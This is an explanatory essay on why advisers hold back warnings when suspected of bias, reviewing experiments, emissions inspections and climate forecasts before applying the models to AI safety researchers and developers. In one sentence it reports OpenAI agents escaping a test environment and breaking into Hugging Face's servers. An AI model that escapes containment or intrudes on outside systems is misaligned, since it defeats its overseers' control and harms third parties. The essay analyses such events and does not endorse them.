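Fear of seeming wrong can produce contrarians too. Chen and Ishida cite models by Avery and Chevalier and by Levy in which talented experts go against the majority to show that they have better information. In Chen and Ishida's own model, the contrarian does so to show that she wants what the listener wants.

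### Telling the two fears apart

An official can doubt both an adviser's ability and her motives. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites Pavesi and Scotti's finding that wanting to look competent, combined with a conflict of interest, can make honest reporting harder. To find out which fear is influencing advisers, an observer can look at how their reputations change once the truth is known.

As in the earlier examples, the adviser in the table starts with an 80 per cent reputation for honesty or a 50 per cent reputation for competence. The table assumes that honest advisers report what they find and, in the middle column, that biased advisers always warn.

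| | Fear of seeming biased | Fear of seeming wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a warning that proves right | Reputation falls from 80% to 75% | Reputation rises from 50% to 60% |
| Effect of a false alarm | Reputation falls to 50% | Reputation falls to 20% |
| Is it safe to keep quiet about a danger? | Yes, an all-clear raises reputation even if the danger was real | Only if nobody discovers the danger; otherwise reputation falls to 20% |
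| Do better data on outcomes help? | Very little | Yes, they make honest reporting possible, but they can also deter advice that might visibly fail |

The last row reflects what each listener is trying to learn. If the listener never learned more about the truth, Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert could not credibly report anything, because she would always send whichever message made her look most able. In Morris's game, an honest adviser who finds danger and warns can expect a reputation of 69 per cent if the truth comes out and 67 per cent if it never does, both far below the 100 per cent she would get from an all-clear.

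The clearest test of the difference is a warning that comes true. It should repair the adviser's reputation for competence but damage her reputation for impartiality. Researchers need to ask listeners about the two separately, because the effects could cancel out in answers to a single question about trust. The test works only if listeners suspect advisers mainly of a bias towards warning. If they thought a bias towards reassurance was equally likely, a correct warning would improve both reputations.

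## Do people behave as the models predict?

Unbiased advisers in a laboratory game learned to give false advice when clients might mistake them for biased ones. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh built the game to test several theories of advice, including the logic of Morris's model. Eighty undergraduates at Indiana University played it in 2011, half as advisers and half as clients.

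### Recommending the wrong project

The consultant knows which of two projects, A or B, is worth $10 to the client and which is worth nothing. The client knows only that each is equally likely to be the good one. He also has a project of his own, worth anything up to $10, and only he knows how much. After the consultant recommends A or B, the client chooses one of the three. An unbiased consultant earns $8 if the client chooses either A or B, while a biased one earns $10 for A and $5 for B. Neither type of consultant earns anything if the client chooses his own project. Recommending A is therefore like giving a warning, the message that biased advisers favour, and recommending B is like giving an all-clear.

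Suppose half the consultants are biased and always recommend A, while the unbiased ones tell the truth. In 100 meetings, clients hear A recommended 75 times, and A is the good project in 50 of those. They hear B recommended 25 times, and it is always the good project. A client who hears A should value that project at $6.67, and his own project will be worth more than that a third of the time. A client who hears B should always accept it. An unbiased consultant can therefore expect $5.33 from recommending A and $8 from recommending B, so she earns more by recommending B even when she knows that A is the good project.

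Clients who foresee this will trust both recommendations less, which starts the same unravelling as in Morris's game. Chung and Harbaugh show that no informative equilibrium exists when half the consultants are biased and nobody minds lying.

The students played ten rounds of each version of the game, with a different partner each round. The table gives results for the last five rounds, when they had had time to learn.

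| | Client knows the consultant is unbiased | Client knows the consultant is biased | Client cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased consultant recommends B when A is better | 10% | – | 51% |
| Biased consultant recommends A when B is better | – | 41% | 56% |
| Client accepts a recommendation of A | 81% | 45% | 52% |
| Client accepts a recommendation of B | 76% | 77% | 72% |

Unbiased consultants held back a true recommendation of A five times as often when clients could not tell who was biased. The increase appeared in all four sessions of the experiment. Fear of seeming wrong cannot easily explain the increase, because the game was anonymous and a consultant who misled a client did not face that client again in the same version.

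The advice was still useful. When clients could not tell who was biased, recommendations were right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent the theory predicts if advisers do not mind lying. The 40 students acting as consultants differed widely in their willingness to lie. When they stood to gain from lying, seven lied at least 80 per cent of the time and eight lied less than 20 per cent. This fits Morris's view that an adviser who values truth for its own sake is harder to silence.

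The unbiased consultant differs from Morris's honest adviser in that she gains nothing when the client chooses well, so the only harm she suffers from a false recommendation is a bad conscience. An honest adviser also cares about the bad decision that follows, so she should be less willing to lie. The consultants also lost a sale immediately if they aroused suspicion, whereas in Morris's game suspicion makes later advice less persuasive. The experiment therefore shows that people notice the incentive to avoid a suspect message and respond to it, but not how much an honest adviser must care about the future before she lies.

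In another version of the game, consultants gave false advice even though clients knew they were unbiased. B was worth only $5 to clients even when it was the better project. When B was better, consultants still recommended A 62 per cent of the time, because they expected clients to accept A more readily. Economists call this pandering. It is a third reason for advisers to distort what they know, alongside fear of seeming biased and fear of seeming wrong.

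### Do listeners allow for the silence?

The clients correctly became more suspicious of A when they could not tell who was biased, but they accepted B too often. Given how often consultants lied, clients would have earned the most on average by accepting B 66 per cent of the time. They accepted it 72 per cent of the time, and they grew more willing to accept it as the rounds went on. Chung and Harbaugh suggest that some clients did not realise that even unbiased consultants had a reason to lie, but they caution that four sessions are too few to be sure.

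If listeners do make this mistake, advisers' silence will leave them too lenient. Morris's model rules this out by assuming that the official takes that silence into account.

A larger study of university students found a similar mistake. Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared what students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about contentious political subjects in private and in public. About 300 students rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten were sensitive, on subjects such as reparations for slavery, trigger warnings and the removal of Confederate statues. The other five served as a comparison because students thought agreeing and disagreeing were about equally acceptable.

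Half the students read that the researchers would share only combined results and that nobody would link their answers to their names. The other half read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers and that the laboratory already had their names on file. Both notices were true, although the researchers removed the names before they shared anything.

Students who thought others might identify them gave answers closer to the view that their campus found acceptable. The average shift was 0.24 standard deviations, or about half a point on the scale. That is a quarter of the gap between the private answers of students who called themselves liberal and those of the rest. Answers to the five comparison statements did not shift in this way. On a separate question, about 30 per cent of students in the private group wrote that disrupting a controversial speaker's talk was acceptable,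 compared with about 40 per cent in the public group.

A shift of this kind need not destroy information. If every student had moved by exactly half a point, a listener could have subtracted half a point from each answer. Braghieri therefore measured how much the answers revealed about three things that the prospect of publicity could not affect. The first two were the student's political ideology and how much of a possible $100 prize the student would give to a women's organisation, both reported before the student saw either notice. The third was whether the student signed an anonymous petition for sexual harassment training about two weeks later.

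Public answers revealed 25 to 50 per cent less about these things than private ones did. Students changed their answers in public by different amounts, so a listener who heard an acceptable opinion could not tell whether the speaker held it or had greatly changed their answer. The published version of the study, Braghieri (2024), added a second campus, in San Diego, and put the loss of information at 30 to 50 per cent, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*.

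The students furthest from the accepted view shifted their answers most. The effect grew steadily from the liberal to the conservative end of the scale, so public answers understated the gap between liberals and other students by about a third. In Loury's account, by contrast, moderates fall silent while extremists go on speaking. A likely reason for the difference is that the students' answers didn't affect any decision. A biased adviser in Morris's game accepts the damage to her reputation because her warning gets her the decision she wants, but a conservative student had nothing to gain by giving an unpopular answer on a questionnaire.

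Braghieri then paid other students for accurate guesses about the results. They estimated the average private answers fairly well from the public ones, but most did not realise that political ideology distinguished the students who shifted a lot from the rest. More of them expected large shifts from white and male students. They also thought that public agreement with certain statements revealed much more about a speaker's politics than it did. Orlando reports that, in the published version, students who received no reminder about social pressure tended to take their peers' public statements at face value.

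These results support the theory's claim that speakers hide suspect opinions and listeners lose information. They are weaker evidence about why speakers do it. The students probably weren't afraid of seeming wrong, since no later event could prove an opinion about trigger warnings mistaken. But some may have wanted to avoid disapproval, whatever others concluded about their values. Nobody was going to ask them for advice later, so the study does not test whether people protect their reputations in order to be believed.

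### Who would warn of an unlikely disaster?

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies that looked at warnings more directly, with 5,342 participants. They included members of the public in the United States and China, local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. Many were reluctant to warn of unlikely but very large risks, because they expected others to blame them if nothing happened.

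In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus appearing within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would learn their names and 5.25 if they would stay anonymous. Their concern about blame was 4.12 if named and 2.90 if anonymous. Because the researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, the difference is good evidence that concern for their reputations made people less willing to warn.

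Another study compared two storms with roughly equal expected deaths. One had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and the other had a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when warning of the unlikely storm (a rating of 3.67) than when warning of the likely one (3.24). Elected local officials in the United States also preferred anonymity more strongly when a large loss of revenue was unlikely than when a smaller loss was almost certain.

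Fear of seeming wrong explains this pattern well, since someone who warns of a 1 per cent risk will almost certainly appear mistaken. But fear of seeming biased would also produce it, because a false alarm hurts the adviser's reputation more than a correct warning does in Morris's game.

The participants' descriptions do not separate the two fears either. They expected people to see them as overly alarmist and as responsible for wasted money. "Alarmist" could mean someone who misjudged the evidence this time or someone who would have warned regardless of the evidence.

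Two further results offer a little evidence about why people hold back warnings. People were much more willing to warn if others had already done so, because they would not bear the blame alone. This resembles the shared blame in models of herding, where managers fear looking incompetent. Someone who feared looking like a zealot would care who had warned earlier, and might hesitate to join people known as zealots. People were also more willing to warn when they had objective evidence, which fits both fears, because evidence that others can check protects an adviser's reputation for both judgement and impartiality.

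People who warn have some reason to expect blame. When Caviola and colleagues asked judges and lawyers about a decision to warn, the respondents thought it less justified if the danger had not materialised, even though the decision was the same. Both models predict this, so the result does not show which of the two fears is justified.

The participants were also imagining what they would do. A real expert might have more to lose from a warning or feel a stronger duty to give one.

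*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested fear of seeming wrong separately from fear of seeming biased. Advisers in its laboratory game wanted only to seem well informed, yet they often misreported what they knew, even when honest reporting could have been an equilibrium. An expert's caution outside the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of fear of seeming biased unless the simpler explanation, fear of seeming wrong, can be ruled out.

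### Do customers stay away?

Ely and Välimäki's prediction that demand will collapse has less experimental support than Morris's prediction that advisers will stay silent. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) ran a laboratory experiment in which one long-run player faced a series of newcomers, as the mechanic faces a series of motorists. They varied whether the newcomers could see the long-run player's past choices. A visible record could help or harm that player, depending on the version of the game.

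Concern for reputation seldom did harm, but it also helped less than the theory implies. When it conflicted with concern for other people, concern for others was much stronger. The mechanic faces this conflict when he considers a tune-up he knows is the wrong repair, because he would have to hurt his current customer to impress the next one. If people are unwilling to do that, customers have a reason to keep coming.

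The bad-reputation model allows for this exception. The mechanic's business survives if enough mechanics are committed to honesty, and such people may not be rare in a laboratory. Even occasional honesty could be enough if it does not depend on reputation. Motorists in the earlier example would hire a mechanic they trusted if he replaced a little over a third of the engines that needed it. The unbiased consultants in Indiana made the suspect recommendation in 49 per cent of the cases that called for it, though the comparison is rough because the two games have different stakes.

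Real garages provide evidence about how customers react to unwelcome verdicts. In most of California in the early 1990s, drivers needed a certificate showing that their vehicle had passed an emissions test, usually every two years. Private garages did the testing and could also profit from repairing vehicles that failed. A failure was therefore suspect, like the mechanic's recommendation to replace an engine. Inspectors could help a car pass by warming it up before they measured its exhaust, or by being lenient when they checked the equipment under the hood.

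*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that customers could generally give inspectors a reason to help them pass. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) examined how they did this, and found that customers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their vehicle than to one that had failed it. A 2001 draft of that paper estimated that failing one more vehicle a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

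The garages behaved accordingly. Hubbard compared their inspections with random roadside tests by state officials. After allowing for differences between the vehicles, he found that private inspectors' actions had cut the failure rate from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent. The exception was late-model cars inspected at new-car dealers, which were no less likely to fail there than in the state's tests. A warranty covered emissions repairs on these cars, so a failure gave their owners less reason to take their business elsewhere.

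Differences between garages support the same explanation. Cars were more likely to fail at chain stores and at garages with many inspectors, where each inspector had less to gain from winning the firm a loyal customer. Customers also behaved as if they had seen only a few inspection results and thought garages differed greatly. A single failed test could therefore change a customer's opinion of a garage considerably, as a single replaced engine does in the model.

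Hubbard's findings fit two parts of the bad-reputation model: customers judge an expert by one verdict, and the expert avoids the verdict that drives them away. The findings do not show the collapse in demand that the model predicts. In Ely and colleagues' model, clients must be free to stay away from experts altogether, but Californian drivers had to have the test and could only change garages.

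The garages' motive was also different from the honest mechanic's. Motorists in the model want the right repair, but most Californian drivers wanted to pass whatever the state of their car, and the extra pollution harmed the public. A lenient inspector was giving customers what they wanted, which is closer to pandering than to an honest expert's attempt to look honest. Similarly, an official who wants to hear that an AI model is safe might reward a researcher for saying so, even if he had never suspected her of bias.

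German evidence suggests that reputation can restrain dishonest garages, which is its usual beneficial effect. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used data from the German Automobile Association, which regularly checks garages across the country. Garages had more incentive to overcharge if they cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble. This is not strong evidence against the bad-reputation effect, because the honest mechanic's mistake in the model is to do too small a repair. A garage that made this mistake would look well behaved in a study of overcharging.

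### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

Critics have long accused climate scientists of raising alarms to attract attention and research funding, whatever the evidence shows. This kind of suspicion is central to Morris's model, which predicts that scientists who want to avoid the charge will tend to make forecasts that are too mild.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed comparisons between past forecasts and what later happened. Most of the forecasts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the panel's models projected. The panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases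 that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Leaving out those gases lowers a forecast of warming even if nobody intends to understate it.

Other forecasts were accurate or too high. Warming since 1990 had been in the upper part of the range projected in 2001. One comparison, by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., found that the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Later temperature forecasts, taken together, agreed with observations, while sea level rose faster than two of the three earlier reports had projected. The IPCC's 2007 statement on hurricanes was slightly stronger than the one ten experts with differing views published three years later. Brysse and colleagues conclude that if climate scientists have a bias, it is towards underestimating change. The record supports this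 best for sea level and Arctic ice, and hardly at all for temperature.

They call the tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it mainly to the scientific values of restraint and detachment, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. Oreskes, a historian of science, has also said that scientists believe conservative estimates protect their credibility, according to Grist's *Scientists are underplaying climate effects* (2011). The Guardian's *The real reason some scientists downplay the risks of climate change* (2019), which introduced a book on how scientists respond to pressure when they assess environmental risks, brought the argument to a wider public.

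Brysse and colleagues suggest that fear of hostile critics may also play a part. They cite attacks on several prominent climate scientists, including Stephen Schneider. Critics often quoted Schneider's remark about the need to "offer up scary scenarios" as proof that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose. In the full passage, Schneider described a conflict between being effective and being honest, and hoped scientists could be both. A scientist who saw how critics used the remark might well choose milder wording.

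In this last explanation, which is close to Morris's, the scientist avoids alarming statements because listeners associate such statements with people who have an agenda. The demand for extra evidence is closer to fear of seeming wrong, which makes experts shade their answers towards what their audience already expects. The two fears are hard to separate here because the most alarming forecasts were usually also the most surprising. Forecasts can also be too low for reasons unrelated to reputation. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the climate may respond to warming suddenly and unevenly, so that honest forecasts lag behind events.

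Forecast errors also cannot show what the scientists privately believed. A scientist who projected a rise of 2 millimetres a year may have expected 3 and held back, or may have expected 2. Comparing scientists' anonymous estimates with those they sign, as Braghieri compared students' private and public answers, would help distinguish caution in public from an honest mistake.

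## What do the models imply for safety researchers suspected of doom bias?

AI safety researchers face much the same charge as climate scientists, that they would raise the alarm whatever they found. If an official suspects them of this doom bias, Morris's model applies with few changes.

### From the model to real warnings

The listeners are officials, legislators and voters who cannot judge the evidence for themselves. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. He accused it and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" (Ough, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, 2026). Within a month, the speaker of New York's city council had asked him to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

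A warning here is any statement that calls for more restriction, such as advice to delay a release. Researchers seldom issue a formal all-clear. They usually say nothing, and officials may take their silence as reassurance.

Whether the listener later learns if a warning was true depends on the danger. People will soon find out whether a researcher was right that a chatbot's safeguards are weak, but if she warns that a future system could escape human control and the government blocks that system, nobody will ever know. In Morris's game, a warning damages an honest adviser's reputation about as much whether or not the listener later learns the truth.

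The researcher needs officials to believe her future warnings because she expects later systems to be more dangerous. The faster she thinks AI is advancing, the more later decisions matter to her compared with the present one.

The bad-reputation model fits fewer cases, mainly formal evaluations that an agency has to commission, because most warnings reach officials free of charge.

### What she would leave out

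Morris's model implies that a suspected researcher will drop minor warnings first, to save her credibility for major ones. Suppose the later decision has an importance of 100 to her. If officials think she is 80 per cent likely to be honest, then by the thresholds calculated earlier, she will report any danger with an importance of about 3 or more. The cut-off rises to 8 if they put the chance at 50 per cent, and to 13 if they put it at 20 per cent. Officials who distrust her would hear about fewer small faults, and might conclude that she cares only about the end of the world.

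Her silence is also weak evidence of safety, so an official who thinks "even the doomers aren't complaining" has learned very little. In the earlier example, in which honest researchers report half the danger they find, an all-clear still leaves the chance of danger at 42 per cent. If there is also an even chance that she never examined the system, her silence leaves it at 46 per cent.

If officials mainly suspect a safety researcher of a bias towards warning, being proved right may not restore their trust. Each correct warning then cuts the odds that she is honest by a quarter, so five in a row would lower her reputation from 80 to 49 per cent. A truthful all-clear would restore it, but she can give one only if she finds a system that seems safe.

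### Who suspects doom bias?

Many of the accusations concern money. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces more than $1 billion of funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money.

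Sacks also cited polls in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as evidence that the donors' money had changed American opinion. The comparison can't show this, because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

Other critics blame ideology. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, said the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). In the same week, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Trump's reaction is consistent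 with the prediction that events will not restore trust in those who gave warnings. However, the official in Morris's model wants to make the right decision, whereas a president who has promised to speed up AI development may have other reasons to reject a warning.

The reaction to Coxon's resignation shows how listeners judged one adviser. Parker Thayer, a researcher, saw it as the start of a well-funded campaign for regulation and pointed out that accounts known for warning of extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called it a "psy op".

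In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) looked at Coxon's past instead. In 2021, before Coxon worked on frontier AI, he was a fellow at a London college that had reportedly received effective-altruist grants. The next year he reportedly won a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation close to the movement. Goertzel concludes that Coxon already believed in the danger when he joined the companies, and that what he saw there was not the source of his belief.

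Coxon could be biased even though his fear seems heartfelt, as Goertzel accepts, because the biased adviser in Morris's model can be sincere. If Coxon would have given the same warning whatever he saw at Anthropic, officials can learn nothing about Anthropic from it. But his past does not show that he would have, since someone who worried about AI in 2021 might have changed his mind if the companies had turned out to be careful.

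Coxon is usually said to have left two months before his shares in Anthropic were due to vest. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was not trying to get rich, but much weaker evidence against doom bias, since a zealot would make the same sacrifice.

Another version of the doom-bias charge concerns the whole field. In the satire *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines donors who ignore aviation experts and pay young graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs might fly drones into people. All the graduates think this is likely. Greenwood's point is that if donors hire only people who already believe in a danger, agreement among those people is poor evidence of it.

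### How do the accused reply?

Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors Weiss-Blatt identified, told Roytburg that it funds nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wants to realise its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that the supposed machine consists of hundreds of separate groups. He added that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. He is right about the risk itself, but an official who can't check a warning still has reason to ask who paid for it, because the source of funding affects how likely the speaker was to give the warning even if it were false.

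Others accused the critics of bias in turn. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI. He found that many came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, and that attacks rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston concedes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism. He searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so his results do not show what share of all sceptics have such ties. Even if the critics are biased, the researchers may be biased too.

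The model implies that the most useful reply would come from people nobody suspects of doom bias. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander was answering the claim that companies invent the danger for profit, but the survey also bears on doom bias, because few of these researchers owe their careers to safety donors. It shows that concern extends well beyond the safety field, though not that any particular warning is right.

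*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the AI experts least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This result is harder to interpret, because safety researchers can say that people become worried when they learn more, while their critics can say that only worried people bother to learn. Surveying the same experts before and after they studied the subject would help to decide between these explanations.

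### Do researchers keep warnings to themselves?

No published survey appears to measure how often AI researchers hold back warnings. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, has invited staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI to take an anonymous survey about raising concerns, and plans to publish a report. Testing Morris's model would require asking people why they kept quiet as well as whether they did.

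For now, the evidence is mainly personal accounts. The closest to Morris's model comes from Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that studied how to prepare for very advanced AI. Brundage left in 2024 partly to warn people more effectively, because warnings from industry "are often dismissed as hype", as Fortune (2024) reported. He worried that listeners would doubt his motives, and he wanted them to believe him in future. But he expected them to suspect a commercial motive, and he responded by changing jobs instead of keeping quiet. He also said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish.

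Most of the other accounts involve employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks, according to Fortune (2024). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was suitable to publish. That year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details of those concerns.

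In March 2024 TIME reported that employees at several leading AI companies had privately shared worries for a government-commissioned report, which did not name them. One author described the project as a clearing house for such concerns. This is direct evidence that some staff say things in private that they would not say in public, but it doesn't show whether they feared for their jobs or feared being thought zealots.

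In 2025, after OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to nonprofits that had criticised it, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quoted the post. The risk he described came from criticising his employer, not from warning about an AI system.

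There is a hint that a reputation for doom bias can also damage a career. Goertzel wrote, perhaps half in jest, that he would probably hire Coxon to train models if Coxon weren't a doomer. Fear of losing job offers would give researchers a stronger reason to hold back warnings than the wish to be believed later.

All these accounts come from people who eventually spoke to someone, so they could understate the problem by missing researchers who successfully hid their concerns. The accounts support the claim that some AI researchers have kept concerns out of public view, but they offer very little evidence that those researchers did so to avoid looking like zealots.

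### The October 2026 dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the reason for silence matters. In October 2026 it became public that the company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the three had done.

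In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He said on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

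Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says she asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

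The three said that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They wrote this within days of losing their jobs and didn't say how many colleagues had told them so. OpenAI says its published policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the company to protect whistleblowers. In 2024, OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

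Whichever account is right, this is not the political correctness effect. OpenAI did not accuse the three of exaggerating danger, and they could have lost their jobs without anyone concluding that they were zealots. Fear of dismissal could silence researchers even if every official trusted them completely.

The two causes of silence should also lead to different behaviour when people resign. Someone who fears her employer can speak more freely after leaving, unless a confidentiality agreement still binds her, but someone who fears looking like a zealot has the same reason to keep quiet. Coxon announced his warning as he resigned, and Brundage left partly to escape limits on what he could say. Both cases suggest that fear of employers matters more, although two people who chose to speak are weak evidence about those who left quietly.

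A reputational explanation closer to Loury's would be possible if managers treated safety concerns as a sign of disloyalty, because employees would then hide their concerns to seem loyal. This explanation is compatible with Balesni's account but not with OpenAI's, and what the two sides have published does not settle the matter.

The dismissals could still make suspicion of doom bias more harmful. Outside evaluators such as METR can check what a company's researchers tell them and publish evidence. If employees become afraid to share details with evaluators, officials will have to rely more on judgement they can't verify, and they are least inclined to believe the judgement of a researcher they suspect of bias.

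### Why do so many researchers warn anyway?

Many safety researchers voice their warnings publicly, though a simple reading of Morris's model would lead us to expect them to stay quiet. Coxon's posts had received 173 million views by late September, according to Johnston. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), publicly agreed with Coxon while still employed there. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

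In the model, the size of the danger can explain much of this. With the numbers used earlier, even a researcher whom officials hardly trust would hold back only if a later decision mattered about six times as much to her as the present one. Coxon believes companies are racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. If he is right, no later decision could matter more than stopping them, so he has no reason to save his credibility for later.

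Researchers also have more than one audience. Coxon's warning did little to improve his reputation in the White House, but dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action after he gave it. A researcher who has given up on persuading one official loses nothing by annoying him, and she may find others who trust her.

Warnings can also become safer to give as more honest people give them, because a smaller share then comes from zealots. Johnston describes a "preference cascade" after Coxon's resignation, in which people voiced opinions they had kept to themselves once they saw others doing so. But the poll he cites found only that AI had become more prominent in the public's mind, and in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed slowing down.

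Critics have a simpler explanation, that zealots always warn. The model allows for this too, so we can't tell from the number of loud warnings whether honest researchers are speaking freely. A better test would be whether researchers who warn of extinction keep quiet about lesser faults, as the model predicts. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's safety researchers often publish reports on the risks of AI systems, which counts somewhat against the prediction. But Morris's argument doesn't apply to hard information, such as a report with results that others can reproduce. The prediction concerns faults that researchers suspect but can't prove, and nobody has compared their private views of these faults with what they say.

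### When reassurance is the suspect message

Among people who work on AI safety, a researcher may damage their reputation by saying that the risk is low. Colleagues and donors might wonder whether the researcher has stopped caring about safety or wants a job at an AI company. Morris's argument then implies that an honest researcher who finds little danger has a reason to exaggerate it, rather than a reason to hold back warnings.

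There is little evidence that this happens. Olvera (2026), who has long been involved in effective altruism, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many people in the movement, including some in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. She adds that much of the movement is not speaking up. That resembles the silence of moderates in Loury's account. But Olvera was writing while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name, and the moderates may have been avoiding that fight rather than their colleagues' disapproval.

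Most safety researchers speak to officials and colleagues at the same time. If officials suspect a researcher of always warning and colleagues suspect her of always reassuring, the two suspicions can partly cancel out. For example, say both audiences think she is 80 per cent likely to be honest, and her evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. If she finds danger and says so publicly, she can expect a reputation of 69 per cent among officials and 100 per cent among colleagues. If she finds danger but publicly reports none, she can expect 100 per cent among officials and 56 per cent among colleagues.

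If she cares equally about both audiences, telling the truth gives her a better reputation on average, at 84 per cent against 78 for hiding the danger. Hiding it would improve her reputation overall only if she gave officials' opinion more than 58 per cent of the weight. Likewise, when she finds no danger, she would gain from a false alarm only if she gave her colleagues' opinion more than 58 per cent.

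This protection works only when both audiences hear the same statement. A researcher who could speak to each in private might reassure the officials and alarm her colleagues. The protection also depends on who controls her career. She has more reason to overstate a danger if her salary and grants come from safety donors, and more reason to play it down if she hopes for a government post. An official interpreting her advice would therefore learn more by asking who will decide on her next job than whether she belongs to the safety movement.

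## What do the models imply for developers suspected of commercial bias?

Officials also hear about the dangers of AI systems from the companies that build them. A developer usually knows its own system better than anyone else, but it also makes money from it, and listeners disagree about how that biases what it says about the dangers. Some expect companies to play down dangers to sell their products, while others expect them to exaggerate dangers to make their products look powerful or to win rules that hurt their rivals. What an honest developer can say without losing trust depends on which bias its listeners suspect.

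### If biased developers always reassure

Suppose the official thinks half of all developers are honest and the rest call every system safe. Morris's model applies with the two messages swapped. If honest developers' evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, an all-clear raises his belief that a system is safe from 50 to only 58 per cent, and lowers his confidence that the developer is honest from 50 to 33 per cent. Even if the system turns out to be safe, that confidence recovers to only 43 per cent.

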